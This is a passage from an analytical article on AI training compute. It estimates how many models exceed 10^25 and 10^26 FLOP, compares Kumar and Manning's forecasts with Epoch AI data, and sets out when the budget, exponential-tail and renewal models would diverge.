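The rate of drift in run sizes now looks less certain. If Opus 4.8 used less than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's training compute grew less than 2.4-fold a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8 in May 2026. If Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, compute grew 5.4-fold a year from the same starting point to June 2026. The usual trend of 4.6-fold a year lies between the two. The disclosure is therefore evidence that Anthropic's ordinary releases have grown slowly, but it is weak evidence about the company's largest run.

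There was enough money to make these runs much larger. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that was $35 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the same price per FLOP would cost about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. A forecaster who assumed that runs grow with spending would have expected far larger models.

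The disclosure also strengthens the case against inferring compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based estimates on older models, and the errors went in both directions. If better algorithms make every new model look larger than it is, the errors no longer cancel out. If all estimates for 2026 were four times too high, as Nesov's was for Opus, then under the budget formula an analyst who counted 17 new runs above 10^26 FLOP should have counted about eight. Kumar and Manning's growth rate for compute is about fourfold a year, so an error of this size would put the count about a year ahead of the true one.

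### Prospects for the end of 2026

Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of 51 to 119. The later Epoch AI table gives no compute figure for eleven large models from the first half of the year, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. If all of them exceeded 10^25, the total was 53 by mid-June, and Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would bring it to 57. The forecast will probably hold if every large release counts as a model, but it could fail if only new base runs count.

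Some Chinese models are just under the EU's cutoff. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below it, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. A small upward revision to the DeepSeek estimate would add a model to the count.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 (range 12 to 38), and Epoch AI's forecast is about 30. There were three such models at the end of 2025, so reaching Kumar and Manning's median would take 21 more in a year. If Anthropic supplied three, the other four leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) would have to supply 18, or between four and five each. Epoch AI counts only base runs, so on Nesov's reading Anthropic would supply two and the other four would have to supply 25, more than six each. Chinese developers are unlikely to make up the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only a tenth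 of the required compute.

Both medians are therefore probably too high, although any hidden runs from 2025 would reduce the number of further models needed to reach them. The count could still reach the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval with nine more models. If Anthropic supplied three, the other four developers would need to supply six.

For 2026, the budget formula gives 17 new runs above 10^26 FLOP, with a largest run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest run were only as big as Grok 4 and the total training budget stayed the same, the compute would be spread over more runs, and 31 would exceed the cutoff. So for the budget model to give a low count, final training runs as a whole must have received less compute than Kumar and Manning assumed, which is plausible given how much developers spend on experiments.

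### When the predicted paths separate

The next table shows how many new runs above 10^26 FLOP each approach predicts for each year. The first three columns of predictions start from Kumar and Manning's median of seven in 2025, and the last three start from the known count of three. The exponential tail multiplies the count by 2.3 a year. In the renewal process, the waits between runs never get shorter and the share of runs above the cutoff stays constant. The budget columns that start from three use the yearly increases from the formula with k = 1 and L = 0.158.

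| Year | Budget, from 7 | Exponential tail, from 7 | Renewal, from 7 | Budget, from 3 | Exponential tail, from 3 | Renewal, from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026 | 17 | 16 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2027 | 23 | 37 | 7 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 2028 | 34 | 86 | 7 | 28 | 37 | 3 |

If the count starts at seven, data for 2026 could rule out the renewal model but could not distinguish between the budget and record models. One possible test accepts the renewal model if there are at most 11 new runs and rejects it if there are more. If runs arrive as a Poisson process, this test would be wrong 5% to 13% of the time, depending on which model is true.

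The forecasts of the budget model and the exponential tail first diverge in 2027, when they are 23 and 37 runs. Choosing the budget model if the count is 29 or lower, and the exponential tail if it is higher, would be wrong about 10% of the time if runs are independent. If all developers' rates also vary together by 30%, the error rate rises to between 20% and 30%. For 2028 the forecasts are 34 and 86, and a dividing line at 50 would give the wrong answer at most about 10% of the time, even with that shared variation. The 2028 count is therefore the first that could settle which model is right.

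If the count starts at three, it takes longer to tell which model is more accurate. The budget model is ahead in 2026, the two are nearly level in 2027, and they differ by only nine runs in 2028. The gap becomes clear in 2029, when the budget model predicts about 37 runs and the exponential tail about 85. Slower growth in compute per run would also delay the comparison. If that growth is 2.4-fold a year, the exponential tail multiplies the count by only 1.6 each year, while the budget model adds 5.5 runs. Starting from seven, the exponential tail then reaches 30 runs in 2028 and the budget model 24, which is too close to tell them apart.

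A count near 34 in 2028 would not rule out an exponential tail, because the tail may be exponential only within a factor of about ten of the largest run. Kumar and Manning project that the largest run in 2028 will be 190 times the 10^26 FLOP cutoff, so in that case the count above the cutoff would have stopped multiplying before 2028. An analyst could repeat the comparison at 10^27 FLOP, where Kumar and Manning's medians imply 2, 8 and 17 new models in 2026, 2027 and 2028.

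Missing compute estimates could produce the same result. Of the nine models from the second half of 2025 that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, only three have a compute estimate. If there were 86 runs above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, as the exponential tail predicts, but Epoch AI could estimate compute for only a third of them, the data would show 29, and an analyst would conclude that the budget model was right.
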